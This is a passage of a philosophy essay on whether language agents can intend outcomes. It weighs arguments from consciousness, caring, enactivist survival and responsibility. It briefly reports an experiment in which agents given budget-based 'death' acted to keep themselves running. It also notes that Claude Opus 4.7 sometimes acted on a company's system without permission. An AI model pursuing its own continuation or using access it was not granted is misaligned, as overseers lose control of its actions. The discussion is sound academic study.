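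Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that psychologists regularly study unconscious motives and biases, and that animal researchers explain insect behaviour without first settling whether insects are conscious. He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on this much less. He suggests that language models may have states that resemble beliefs and desires to a limited degree, but concedes that anyone with a more demanding theory of content will find his case incomplete. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has such a theory, so Shevlin's approach explains how psychologists work without that premise but doesn't refute it.

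Consciousness might also not give a machine what it lacks. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is conscious and intends to draw each sign, but she means nothing by it. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might not understand its words. This is convincing, though the copyist's experience is still about the marks in front of her, as Horgan and Tienson would expect. Krzanowski thinks that understanding also requires commitment to what one's words represent and sensitivity to error. The other two objections to machine intention concern such requirements.

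### Having nothing to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI*, he thought that computers have no sense of self that experiences could enlarge or diminish. He held that we can't understand some of what people say unless we, like them, can feel guilt, shame and embarrassment. A translator who didn't see why a story was embarrassing might choose the wrong words.

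Haugeland's point is about understanding language, and it is plausible for stories like that one. But someone who had never felt embarrassed could still intend to catch a train. A wider argument is needed to show that a system must care about something before it can intend anything.

*Does anything matter to an LLM?*, the abstract of a talk on language models, starts from the idea that a theory of meaning needs some standard of success and failure. It concludes that meaning requires that things can matter, so the internal states of language models can play a cognitive role only if the models have interests of their own.

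One could reply that training or design can supply the standard, just as natural selection sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet without caring. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a difficulty for one form of this reply. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that scores their answers, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey one particular proposition. So we can't assume that training gave a chatbot the intention to communicate that proposition. The difficulty is less serious for the reinforcement learner, whose reward depends on one narrow range of temperatures.

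A critic can reply that a system can fail by a standard without regarding itself as having failed. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, observes that we call a thermometer faulty, rather than mistaken, when it gives a wrong reading. The language agent differs somewhat from the thermometer because it abandons its first plan and calls a technician if the room keeps warming. It treats the warm room as a failure, at least in the sense that it detects the problem and changes its behaviour. This does not show that the failure matters to the agent, but the critic needs a reason to think that intending requires it to matter.

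### Purpose and staying alive

Enactivism, a view of the mind based on the activity of living things, provides such a reason. Its defenders draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1966 that an organism has purposes because it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to survive. Evan Thompson developed the idea. Sugar is food for a bacterium, and therefore good for it, only because the bacterium needs it to live, whereas nothing is good or bad for a thermostat in this way.

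1. A system has purposes of its own only if it must act to keep itself in existence.
2. The controller doesn't have to, since people build it, power it and repair it.
3. So any purposes we find in the controller are really ours.

*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) reports a similar argument that language models lack what Jonas called a "for-itself", because they depend on people to exist and be maintained, and because their loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, comes entirely from outside.

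Dependence on others can't by itself rule out intention. A patient in intensive care depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, and she can still intend to write to her sister. Enactivists will answer that her cells continue to rebuild themselves, whatever help they get. The controller doesn't do this, but it is not obvious why it should decide what she can intend.

According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas rejected the attempt by cybernetics, the science of seemingly self-controlled systems, to explain purpose through self-regulation, and held that we know from experience that purpose is real. If his argument depends on experience, it is less independent of the argument from consciousness than it first appears.

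An old woman who has refused further treatment and does not mind whether she lives another week may still intend to finish a letter to her granddaughter. Her intention doesn't serve her survival, and it would still be an intention if writing shortened her life. An enactivist can say that she could never have had purposes without a body that worked to stay alive. That may be true of how human beings acquire the capacity for purposes, but it doesn't show that everything with this capacity must acquire it in the same way.

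The other test is a machine that does have to maintain itself. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language agents budgets that shrank with every call to the underlying model, and treated running out as death. They ran the agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. One agent woke so often at night that it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval between wakings, it rewrote the file that described who it was and addressed it to the next self to wake up. The agents also changed how they looked for money when mass posting failed, and the researchers reported the project's first outside income.

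Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life. They opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures, and removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The agents could also find out about the experiment. Their "death" was an accounting rule that the researchers could have suspended by changing a number, which nobody can do for a starving animal.

A stricter version might answer that last objection. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) requires a single continuing agent to have a body, take part in conversations whose outcomes affect it, and face real consequences for its continued existence. By this standard, an ordinary assistant that keeps running meets only the second requirement. If engineers can build all three into a machine, the enactive argument rules out intention in current controllers but not in every possible machine.

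But survival probably does not add what was missing. Suppose the hospital gives its language agent a monthly budget and renews the budget only if the vaccines stay cold. The agent now has something to lose. Yet its states about the room, its plans and its commands could be the same as before, and it would be strange if the agent could intend to cool the room only once it had a budget to lose. The budget might give it a new reason to cool the room, just as a temporary worker who cares only about his wages still intends to keep the vaccines cold.

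Even if machines can intend outcomes, not every self-correcting system does. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that agency becomes a useless concept if we attribute it wherever an observer can name a preferred state. Enactivists are right to demand a stricter test, but tests of planning and commitment already exclude a fixed feedback loop, and we can apply them without asking whether the system is alive.

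### Answering for what one does

The third objection is about responsibility. If the manager says she will move the stock on Friday, other people can ask why, point out a clash and blame her if she forgets. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a practice in which speakers take on commitments by making claims. On his view, people keep track of each speaker's commitments and whether she is entitled to them, and can challenge them.

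Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models take no part in the practice of mutual assessment that commitments require. People decide whether a model's output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it. In Fenoglio's account, a commitment is a position in this practice, where others can challenge and sanction whoever holds it. Because a commitment is a position rather than an ability, no improvement in a model's behaviour could show that it has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this position.

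This is a reasonable account of promising and asserting, but commitment in Bratman's sense doesn't require telling anybody. A sailor alone on an island can intend to build a raft with no one to hold him to it. Fenoglio could reply that the sailor learned to make commitments among other people, but an animal that never took part in such a practice might also have intentions, as Anscombe thought. And if new laws gave the language agent a recognised position, we would not expect it to start intending to cool the room on the day they took effect.

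Keshet connects responsibility more closely with what happens inside a system:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. Such an agent needs original intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack both of the things that premise 2 requires.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

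One example is a model that argues for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. That is evidence against the model having a lasting commitment to keep promises, although a model might still keep to a plan within one long task. Keshet also maintains that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, control a model's behaviour. This contrast is too simple, because a notice forbidding access sharply reduced how often Claude Opus 4.7 acted on a real company's system. That looks like at least a weak sensitivity to a reason, however the network computes it.

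Keshet also gives an incomplete description of training, writing that models learn to predict real text and that sampling, the random choice of tokens, plays no part until training is over. This is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This doesn't prove that a model regards its actions as its own, but a description of pretraining alone can't rule it out.

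Keshet's conclusion concerns responsibility rather than intention. A young child who hides her brother's shoes intends to hide them, though we may not hold her morally responsible. So someone could accept the conclusion for every existing language model and still claim that some language agents have intentions. To rule this out, the critic has to rely on premise 4's denial of original intentionality, which needs its own defence.

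### What each side gives up

Anyone who denies that the language agent intends anything still has to explain why treating it as if it did helps us predict its behaviour. Keshet fairly replies that such attributions can be useful without establishing what a system really has, but their success must still have some explanation. If the explanation is a state that represents the outcome and guides many different actions towards it, the sceptic has accepted most of what the defender meant by an intention. The sceptic can insist that a real intention also needs experience or something at stake, but must then admit that the missing element may make no difference to what the agent does.

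We normally treat a person who intends harm as someone we can blame and whose own interests count, but neither follows from having states that guide plans. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, while people set its objectives and limits. They mean the term to exclude humanlike intentions and moral responsibility. Defenders of machine intention who say such a system "intends" an outcome should explain that they mean only that it has states that guide its plans. Otherwise, a hospital might blame its agent for a spoiled batch and overlook the people responsible.

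Moral standing, or whether a system's own interests count, also needs a separate argument. Freire and colleagues note that attributing competence or agency to a machine does not imply that it has experiences or a welfare. A mouse can suffer, so we owe it some consideration even though it can't be held responsible for what it does. A language agent might carry out a plan for weeks even if nothing we did could be good or bad for it. If it had experiences, we might owe it something even if its plans never lasted beyond the next command.
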